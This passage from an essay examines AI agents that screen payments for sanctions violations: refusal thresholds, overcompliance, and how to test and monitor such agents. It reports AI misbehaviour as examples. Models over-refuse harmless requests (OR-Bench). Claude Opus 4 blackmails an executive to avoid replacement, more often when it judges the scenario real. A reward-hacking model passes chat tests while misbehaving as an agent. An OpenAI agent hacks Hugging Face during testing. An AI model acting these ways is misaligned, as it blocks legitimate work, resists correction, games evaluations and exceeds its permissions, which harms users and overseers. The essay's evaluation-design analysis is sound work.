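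The results differ in Italy, where Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, used confidential data from the Bank of Italy and the country's anti-money-laundering authority to compare banks before and after inspections. Inspected banks reported more suspicious transactions, especially if the authority followed up, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This may be because an inspector can criticize a bank for useless reports as well as missing ones, whereas a fine for missed crimes only encourages more reporting.

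The model assumes that a report doesn't usefully indicate how suspicious the bank found the transaction. An AI agent could attach a probability to each report. In the last row of the table, the authorities would then investigate all 100 highly suspicious transactions and 400 of the mildly suspicious ones, and reach about 70 crimes, more than in any row of the table. This works only if banks report the probabilities honestly, and a bank that expects punishment for rating a criminal too low will tell its agent to rate everyone high.

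The same thing can happen inside a company. If an agent holds every payment it finds slightly odd, the person who reviews the holds will soon approve them without reading them.

### The case for accepting some wrongful refusals

Weak screening has let through a great deal of illicit money. BNP Paribas was fined for moving money in violation of sanctions, and HSBC paid $1.9 billion in 2012 in a money-laundering case. In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay about $3 billion. Prosecutors said its automatic monitoring had missed 92 percent of its transactions by value over six years, and that three laundering networks had moved more than $670 million through its accounts.

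A government can also reasonably accept more wrongful refusals than wrongful convictions. A refused customer keeps their liberty and can usually buy a car or a machine elsewhere. Delaying a few honest buyers by several days is a minor harm compared with supplying parts for a missile. A country that demanded near certainty before any refusal would make its sanctions easy to evade, because evaders control most of the evidence.

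The benefits of screening are harder to establish. *Money Laundering* (2006), a review of the research at the time, found weak indications that anti-money-laundering rules had done little to suppress crime, although they did help investigators. Those rules have expanded considerably since, and they differ from sanctions. But a bank that cites the public benefit of its refusals is relying on a benefit that nobody has measured well.

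The argument for tolerating wrongful refusals is strongest when they are brief and no one has to bear many of them. But the exporters in *Broken Relationships* lost customers for years, and a man who shares a listed person's name may trigger the same alert every time he applies for credit. At present, the people wrongly refused pay to correct the screen's mistakes, but if the public benefits from a strict screen, the public could pay instead.

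Some of the harm that people blame on over-screening comes from the sanctions themselves. GTR's *The new iron curtain*, on banking in the former Soviet Union since 2022, describes a case in which access to dollars through a Russian bank ended. If that bank was under sanctions, cutting off that access was part of the sanctions' purpose. A banker interviewed in the article says Uzbekistan is in a very difficult position because it has to comply with the sanctions but can't cut its connections to Russia.

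The causes of Iran's medicine shortages are harder to separate. American sanctions exempt medicine, so a manufacturer that refuses to sell any goes further than the law requires. But the sanctions also cut Iran's oil income and weakened its currency, which made imports more expensive. In October 2020 the United States sanctioned 18 large Iranian banks. A foreign bank may legally process a payment for medicine from one of them, but it has to establish that an exemption applies.

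A useful test for overcompliance is whether the refusal would still have happened if everyone had known all the facts and followed the law exactly. In that case, the dealership would have sold Ramirez the car, but a bank would still have refused to buy oil from a listed company, however many people in Iran needed the revenue. Many medicine cases fall between these two, and counting them all as overcompliance exaggerates how much a better agent could fix.

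### What governments have tried

The usual remedy is to make more transactions clearly lawful. In December 2022 the UN Security Council exempted humanitarian aid from the asset freezes in its sanctions, and later that month OFAC issued matching general licenses across many American sanctions programs. As a result, aid groups no longer had to seek a separate permit for each listed party they might have to pay.

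A general license permits a payment but doesn't require any bank to make it. The bank still has to check that the payment fits the license, and under a no-fault rule it is liable if it gets this wrong. The account that lost $15,000 a year would still lose that much. AI agents might help more than another exemption would, because they could read license terms and compare them with shipping papers, which is the work that made small customers unprofitable.

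Officials can also give a bank a comfort letter, a written assurance that they will not object to a particular kind of deal. Switzerland and the United States used such assurances to set up a payment channel for Swiss companies selling food and medicine to Iran. The companies gave the US Treasury detailed information about their buyers, and the Treasury assured the Swiss bank that it could handle the money. The first payment, in January 2020, covered cancer and transplant drugs worth about €2.3 million. These assurances directly address the fear of a fine for the companies that use them, but each transaction takes a lot of official time, and the process favors large exporters with lawyers over small charities.

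In August 2025 President Trump signed *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans*, an order aimed at banks that drop customers because of their politics, religion or lawful line of business. It told bank regulators to stop criticizing banks for "reputation risk", the danger that a customer will embarrass the bank, and to look for past cases of unfair refusal. In October two regulators proposed a rule to make the change on reputation risk binding. One of them, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, reported in December that the nine largest national banks had restricted lawful industries such as oil, firearms and digital assets between 2020 and 2023.

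The order matters because it gives banks a reason to fear refusing a customer wrongly. But it would not have helped Ramirez, because it was a car dealer that refused him over his name. It also doesn't change the penalties for sanctions violations, so a bank that drops a charity because checking it costs too much may be as safe as before. A bank could even respond to the order by giving cost as its reason for every refusal.

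British law now normally requires a provider to give 90 days' notice and specific reasons before closing a payment account opened since April 28, 2026, with exceptions for suspected crime. The rule is meant to make closures slower and easier to challenge. It helps only existing customers, so a supplier or charity that a company turns away at the first inquiry gets neither notice nor reasons.

No government has offered much to people who share a listed person's name. An American traveler whom airlines keep confusing with someone on a watchlist can apply to the Department of Homeland Security for a redress number, which helps tell the two apart on later trips. A similar number for payments would have spared Ramirez a second refusal. For companies, the column on correspondent banking proposes shared databases in which correspondents could verify a small bank's customers, and wider use of the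 standard identification numbers that already exist for legal entities. Such systems would hold a lot of private information, and someone would have to correct them quickly when they were wrong.

### The same refusal everywhere

Ramirez's family got the car because the dealership applied the alert to only one name. Exporters whose banks lost their correspondents had fewer alternatives. Borchert and colleagues conclude that these firms typically could not just move to another local bank, and they cite an estimate that five banks hold 92 percent of American trade-finance claims. When so few companies control a service, a customer who loses access to one may be unable to find a replacement.

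A handful of AI models could put ordinary purchases in the same position. If one agent wrongly refuses a supplier, the agent at every other company that uses the same model and ownership database may make the same error.

One company's refusal can also lead others to refuse. Suppose an agent estimates a 0.24 percent chance that a supplier is unlawful, then learns that three other companies have refused it. If the agent treats each refusal as separate evidence that triples the odds, its estimate rises to 6 percent, far above the earlier refusal threshold of 0.52 percent. But all three may have refused because of the same false name match, and then the agent has learned nothing new. An agent should ask why another company refused, and ignore the refusal if it can't find a reason that is independent of what it already knows.

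The problem would not be visible in any one company's figures. If a hundred companies each refuse the same 20 suppliers, each company can report only 20 refusals. Someone would have to compare refusals across companies to see that those suppliers had lost all hundred customers. Regulators collect reports of blocked and rejected payments, but not of customers that a company declined before any money moved. The developer of a widely used model, or the vendor of the database behind it, may be the only one able to notice the pattern.

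The company that made the error would be in the best position to fix it. Ramirez sued TransUnion, which had supplied the alert, not the dealer who acted on it, and TransUnion eventually removed the alert from his file. But American credit law gave him a right to sue over careless procedures, and a supplier that an AI agent turns away will often have no such right against anyone. If a few models come to make most of these decisions, a refused customer should be able to take the evidence to one place and have the correction reach every agent that relies on the same data. The company that made the error could not then leave it in place merely because it loses little from the refusals.

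A correction that works everywhere is also valuable to smugglers, because a front company that obtained one with forged shareholder records would pass every agent's checks. Whoever grants the correction would therefore have to check more carefully than a single company would. This is affordable because one thorough check would replace hundreds of hurried ones. Cheaper checking could also bring back some of the small customers that banks dropped when checks were expensive, as long as the companies using these agents don't spend the savings on looking for more reasons to refuse customers.

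## Testing an agent for missed violations and wrongful refusals

After setting a threshold and a stopping rule, a deployer still needs to test whether its agent follows them. A tester can do this by giving the agent transactions whose hidden facts the tester already knows and observing what it does. Kolt (2026) points out in *Superintelligence and Law* that an agent's behavior either complies with the law or breaks it, whatever the agent's legal status. A test can therefore measure behavior without settling what the software "knew".

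### What developers tell their models

OpenAI publishes the rules for its models in its Model Spec, which it revised on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that five values now organize the rules, beginning with "faithfulness to human intent". Deployers and users can't override the top-level rules, which are partly meant to keep models from "violating applicable laws", a phrase quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. The phrase doesn't say how sure an agent must be that an action is illegal, so an agent that sees a 5 percent chance of a violation can't tell from it whether to stop.

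An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) told models to "assume best intentions" when a request was ambiguous. For example, a model asked about "legal insider trading" should explain how executives may lawfully trade their company's shares. This presumption protects lawful users when their meaning is unclear, but it doesn't resolve the doubt when a request is clear, such as "pay this invoice," and the supplier's ownership is uncertain.

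One example in the new version comes closer. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a model that may pay a supplier's recurring invoices under $5,000 without asking, but must stop if there is a problem with the bank details. In another example, a user tells the model to get a $150 airline fee canceled by any means. The airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travelers, and the model may not invent a death in the family. Both answers are fairly obvious. Thezvi complains that many of the new examples are too, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A supplier with two holding companies and no public shareholder records would have been a harder example.

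The update also changed a rule that affects irreversible payments. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* say that in September 2025 the company added a principle that agents should minimize and disclose irreversible actions and prefer reversible ones. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that controlling side effects is now a user-level principle, so a user can explicitly switch it off. A deployer that wants its agent to hold doubtful payments should put that in its own instructions and permissions.

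The approach in Anthropic's January 2026 constitution is closer to the refusal formula. Under it, Claude should imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same request. Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one sender in a thousand, or in a million, would misuse the answer. Others are acceptable even if most senders mean harm, because the possible damage is small. The threshold therefore varies with the stakes, though the constitution gives no figure for a payment. The requester's intentions also matter under the constitution, but a well-meaning accounts clerk can still pay a listed man.

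Models don't always follow these documents. OpenAI concedes that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. *SpecEval* (2025) checked models against their own developers' published rules and found significant gaps. So a deployer can't treat a developer's document as evidence of how its agent will handle an invoice.

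### Building the cases

A good test uses matched pairs of transactions that differ only in the fact that makes one of them unlawful. If the agent stops both, it is reacting to something else in the file, such as a Cypriot address. The tester should build pairs for facts the agent can find, facts someone has falsified, and facts that appear in no record.

| The decisive fact | Unlawful case | Lawful twin | Right response |
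|---|---|---|---|
| Findable | A register shows that the listed man owns the second holding company | The register shows a man with the same name and a different birth date | Stop the first and pay the second |
| Falsified | The supplier sends an altered shareholder list, but the registry's copy names the listed man | Both copies name the same unlisted woman | Stop the first and pay the second |
| Absent | The listed man's driver holds the shares for him, and no record connects them | The driver really owns the shares | Complete the required checks and pay both |

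In the last row, the agent receives identical files for a lawful payment and an unlawful one, so it will stop both equally often. These cases measure how readily the agent refuses when the file doesn't show whether the payment is lawful. They also show the deployer how much risk would remain with even the best agent, so the tester should report them separately from violations the agent could have caught.

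Other pairs should differ only in a name or nationality that makes no legal difference. Suppose an agent sees 1,000 lawful orders twice, once with an Arabic buyer name and once with an English one. It treats 960 pairs alike, refuses only the Arabic-named buyer in 30, and refuses only the English-named buyer in 10. If names made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 450 tests. Every file needs a full birth date, because without one, a name's resemblance to a listed name could be a legitimate reason to ask a question.

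The answer key needs to specify a country and a date, because American and British law can treat the same buyer differently and the Affiliates Rule may return in January. Lawfare's list of things to check in any benchmark includes whether it is stable over time, whether its cases resemble real ones, and whether they could leak into training data.

The tester should also run the whole system that the deployer will use, including its screening software, permissions and instructions, and score it by what happened to the money and goods. An agent may write that it has declined a sale when its cancellation command has illegally refunded a blocked company's deposit.

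### Separate scores for separate failures

A single accuracy figure would not be enough. If 50 payments in a million are unlawful, an agent that makes every payment is right 99.995 percent of the time but misses every violation. Counting only missed violations would not be enough either, because an agent that refuses every payment misses none. The tester needs at least five separate measures.

| Measure | How to calculate it |
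|---|---|
| Missed violations | The share of unlawful cases the agent carried out, separately for findable, falsified and absent facts |
| Wrongful refusals | The share of lawful cases it declined or left on hold past the deadline |
| Useful questions | The share of its questions for which a different answer would have changed its decision |
| Delay | The time to a final decision in lawful cases, for the typical case and the slowest tenth |
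| Calibration | Whether about 1 percent of the transactions it rates at 1 percent turn out to be unlawful |

The tester can check whether the agent's question was useful by running the case again with a different answer. If the agent holds the payment whether the supplier names its owner or refuses to, the question took up the supplier's time without affecting the decision.

The proportion of unlawful cases in a test can distort its results. If half the test cases were unlawful, 98 percent of the alerts from the screening software in the payments example would be correct, compared with 0.24 percent in use. A company that bought the software because of the first figure would get far more false alerts than it expected.

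Testing with unlawful payments at their real rate doesn't work either, because they are too rare. The practical solution is to use two test sets. The first contains many unlawful cases, each paired with a nearly identical lawful one, and is used to measure missed violations. The second replays a long run of the company's past payments, almost all of them lawful, and is used to measure wrongful refusals and delay.

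Calibration needs an adjustment for the same reason. An agent may correctly give an alerted payment a 0.24 percent chance of being unlawful in ordinary business, but that estimate would be far too low on the test set, where half the payments are unlawful. The tester can correct for this by keeping the strength of the agent's evidence and changing the starting odds. An alert multiplies the odds of a violation by 47.5, so the probability that an alerted payment is unlawful is 0.24 percent when one payment in 20,000 is unlawful and 98 percent when half are.

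The scores also need a pass mark. One proposal that Lawfare describes would call an AI's conduct unreasonable if it caused injury more often than the combined rate for all the humans and AIs doing the same kind of work. A deployer could approximate this by giving its compliance staff some of the same files and comparing the results. The staff would sometimes do worse than the agent. The pass mark would also rise as agents improved, which is probably right if deployers are to use the better agents.

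### How many cases a test needs

Suppose an agent handles n unlawful cases without missing any. If its true miss rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, so the tester can be 95 percent confident that the miss rate is below 3/n. After 30 cases without a miss, the rate could still be almost 10 percent. Showing that it is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 cases without a miss.

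A single miss raises the number considerably.

| Misses in the test | Unlawful cases needed to show a rate below 1% | To show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 300 | About 3,000 |
| 1 | About 470 | About 4,700 |
| 2 | About 630 | About 6,300 |

The tester has to choose the number of cases in advance. A tester who sees a miss at case 2,900 and keeps adding cases until the figures look acceptable gives the agent several chances to pass and can no longer claim 95 percent confidence.

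The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent. A tester could produce 3,000 cases by taking 30 ownership structures and changing the names and amounts 100 times. But an agent that overlooks a trust in one version will probably overlook it in the other 99. If the agent passes every case, the tester can conclude only that it probably fails on fewer than about 10 percent of structures, because the test had only 30 independent trials. Inventing thousands of different ways to hide an owner is much harder than changing names, and is likely to take most of the effort in a serious test.

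Ordinary invoices don't need such a strict standard. In the payments example, the cheapest of the three policies misses 14.5 percent of unlawful payments. Testing about 200 varied cases would measure that rate to within five percentage points, which is enough to choose between policies. Missile components justify testing thousands of cases.

Measuring wrongful refusals takes more test cases because they occur in a smaller share of cases. The same policy refuses about 0.1 percent of lawful payments. Estimating that rate to within a third of its value takes about 35,000 lawful cases, but a large company can draw these from its own records. The few unnoticed violations among them would hardly affect the result.

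### What existing tests have measured

The closest thing to a published test of this job is the Federal Reserve study that compared language models with fuzzy matching in sanctions screening. Each model judged 2,756 pairs of names or addresses. Allen and Hatfield report that the models found about 40 percent more true matches than the average fuzzy method on raw text, 17 percent more after the researchers standardized abbreviations and punctuation, and 11 percent more than the best fuzzy method. A vendor that tests its product against an untuned rival can therefore report a much larger improvement than its customers will see.

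On the difficult pairs in the study, the models' scores clustered between 0 and 10 or between 90 and 100. This helped with matching names, because raising the cutoff from 80 to 95 made little difference. But an agent needs intermediate probability estimates to know when to ask a question, and the study doesn't show that a score of 95 means a 95 percent chance of a match.

Allen and Hatfield also used results from the same data to choose the score limits, 45 and 98, for sending doubtful pairs to a language model. A deployer would need to check these limits on its own customers. The study did not test hidden ownership or end use.

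Commercial screening is already moving beyond names. OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026) compares the change to a conversation in which someone asks "Which Stephen?" and a friend answers with the school he went to. Language models can use such background to tell two people apart. (OpenSanctions supplies sanctions data, so it benefits when customers want more of it.) A test made of name pairs would not measure this ability.

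Tests of over-refusal measure how often a model turns down harmless requests that sound dangerous. Cui and colleagues built one of the largest, *OR-Bench* (2025), by using language models to turn harmful prompts into about 80,000 borderline but acceptable ones. Across the 32 models they tested, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more acceptable ones, with a correlation close to 0.9. Models mostly seemed to become safer by refusing more prompts of both kinds, whereas a better model would distinguish between them. An agent whose developer trains it only on missed violations could also come to refuse more acceptable requests.

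But an invoice for machine parts doesn't sound dangerous, so an agent could do very well on *OR-Bench* and still refuse every supplier with a holding company in Cyprus.

Other tests give an agent an incentive to break a rule. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), Li and colleagues gave 12 models 40 workplace scenarios, each with a performance target that was easier to reach by breaking an ethical, legal or safety rule. One version of each scenario ordered the agent to hit the target, and another only rewarded it for doing so. Violation rates ranged from 1.3 percent to 71.4 percent, with nine of the models between 30 and 50 percent. Those models are now about a year old or more, so their rates are weak evidence about current models. The range still shows that a deployer can't assume that capable models all behave alike under pressure.

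In these scenarios, the agent can see that it is breaking a rule, but an agent may pay a hidden owner without meaning to break any rule. None of the Federal Reserve study, *OR-Bench*, and Li and colleagues' benchmark tests whether an agent would look for a hidden owner, recognize a forged register, or stop looking at a sensible point. A deployer therefore can't judge those abilities from their scores.

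### Why a good score can mislead

An agent may behave better when it recognizes a test. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced, and told it to consider first whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55 percent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5 percent of the runs where it concluded that it was being tested. The researchers did not control what the model concluded, so the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways. But the gap is large enough to be a concern for tests that use invented companies and unusually tidy paperwork, which an agent may recognize as artificial.

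Thezvi quotes a top-level rule in OpenAI's new Spec that GPT should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task shows signs of being an evaluation. The rule is sensible, but a tester can't assume that a model obeys it. Better test cases use copies of real files in the company's ordinary software, with the final payment command disconnected, because an agent that sends real money to a listed person during a test has broken the law. CNA reports that OpenAI disclosed that one of its own agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face during testing.

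Training can raise a model's test score without much improving its behavior outside the test. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and begun to misbehave more widely. They gave it ordinary safety training with chat-like prompts. The model then behaved well on tests that resembled chats but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, so anyone who ran only the chat tests would have missed the remaining problem.

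It would be a mistake to train a payments agent on thousands of invoices with hidden holding companies and then test it on more of them, because it might have learned only to distrust holding companies. The test should include arrangements that the training left out, such as trusts or a nephew who acts as go-between, as well as lawful companies with elaborate structures. The people who write these cases should not share them with the people who train the agent. They should also replace the cases regularly, because a developer can learn a great deal from a list of the agent's failures.

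A good test result can go out of date even if nobody cheats. OpenAI revised its Spec at least five times between September 2025 and October 2026. The model may also change under the same name. OpenAI reports that in January 2026 it accidentally reduced GPT-5.2's thinking time on one ChatGPT setting, and restored it on February 4. An agent relying on that setting would have done less work on each case than it did when the deployer tested it. The deployer should therefore record the model version, settings, instructions and sanctions data behind each result, and repeat a short version of the test whenever any of them changes. A few hundred cases would be enough to detect a serious decline, but not a rise in the miss rate from 0.1 to 0.2 percent.

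### Monitoring an agent in use

The deployer can slip invented unlawful invoices into the agent's normal work, with the last step of the payment blocked, instead of waiting for real violations, which are rare. If the deployer adds 25 a month and the agent catches every one for a year, that would show that it misses fewer than about 1 percent of violations of the kinds included. The agent has less reason to suspect a test when an invented invoice arrives between two real ones.

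Real violations also come to light later, when a government lists a new company or publishes an indictment. The deployer should then search its old payments for the names and addresses involved, and rerun any matching transaction with only the information available at the time. The result will show whether the agent could have known. If it couldn't, a stricter threshold might have made it refuse more honest suppliers without catching this one.

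Refusals are easier to study because there are more of them. Someone other than the original reviewer should thoroughly investigate a random sample of refusals, including some where the customer never complained. Looking only at successful appeals is a poor substitute because many customers give up. The deployer should also compare refusal rates by country and type of name, and track how long holds last. If reviewers release 99 percent of holds within ten seconds, they have probably stopped reading them.

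Monitoring is of little use unless someone can act on it quickly. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after releasing it, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content. A deployer likewise needs a way to restore the previous version of its agent, and a person with the authority to order it.

The refusal threshold depends only on how much harm a missed violation or a wrongful refusal does, so most bad test results are not a reason to change it. If suppliers that the agent gives a 4 percent chance of being unlawful turn out to be unlawful only 0.4 percent of the time, the estimates are wrong. With correct estimates, those suppliers would fall below the 0.52 percent threshold and the agent would pay them. If the agent keeps missing forged registers, it needs to get the originals from the registry. Lowering the threshold wouldn't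 help, because the agent rates suppliers with forged registers as safe.

The deployer should change the threshold when it learns that its cost estimates were wrong. If each wrongful refusal turns out to cost suppliers and the company $6,000 instead of $2,000, the threshold rises to about 1.6 percent. If the legislature doubles the maximum fine and the deployer accepts that as a measure of the harm, the threshold falls to about 0.26 percent. The deployer should also change the threshold if a court or regulator sets a different standard of belief for the rule.

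If the agent refuses otherwise identical buyers with Arabic and English names at different rates, raising the threshold would reduce refusals for both groups but might leave the gap between them as wide as before. The deployer should instead have a person decide whether to refuse in the affected cases, and find out what in the software is responding to the name.
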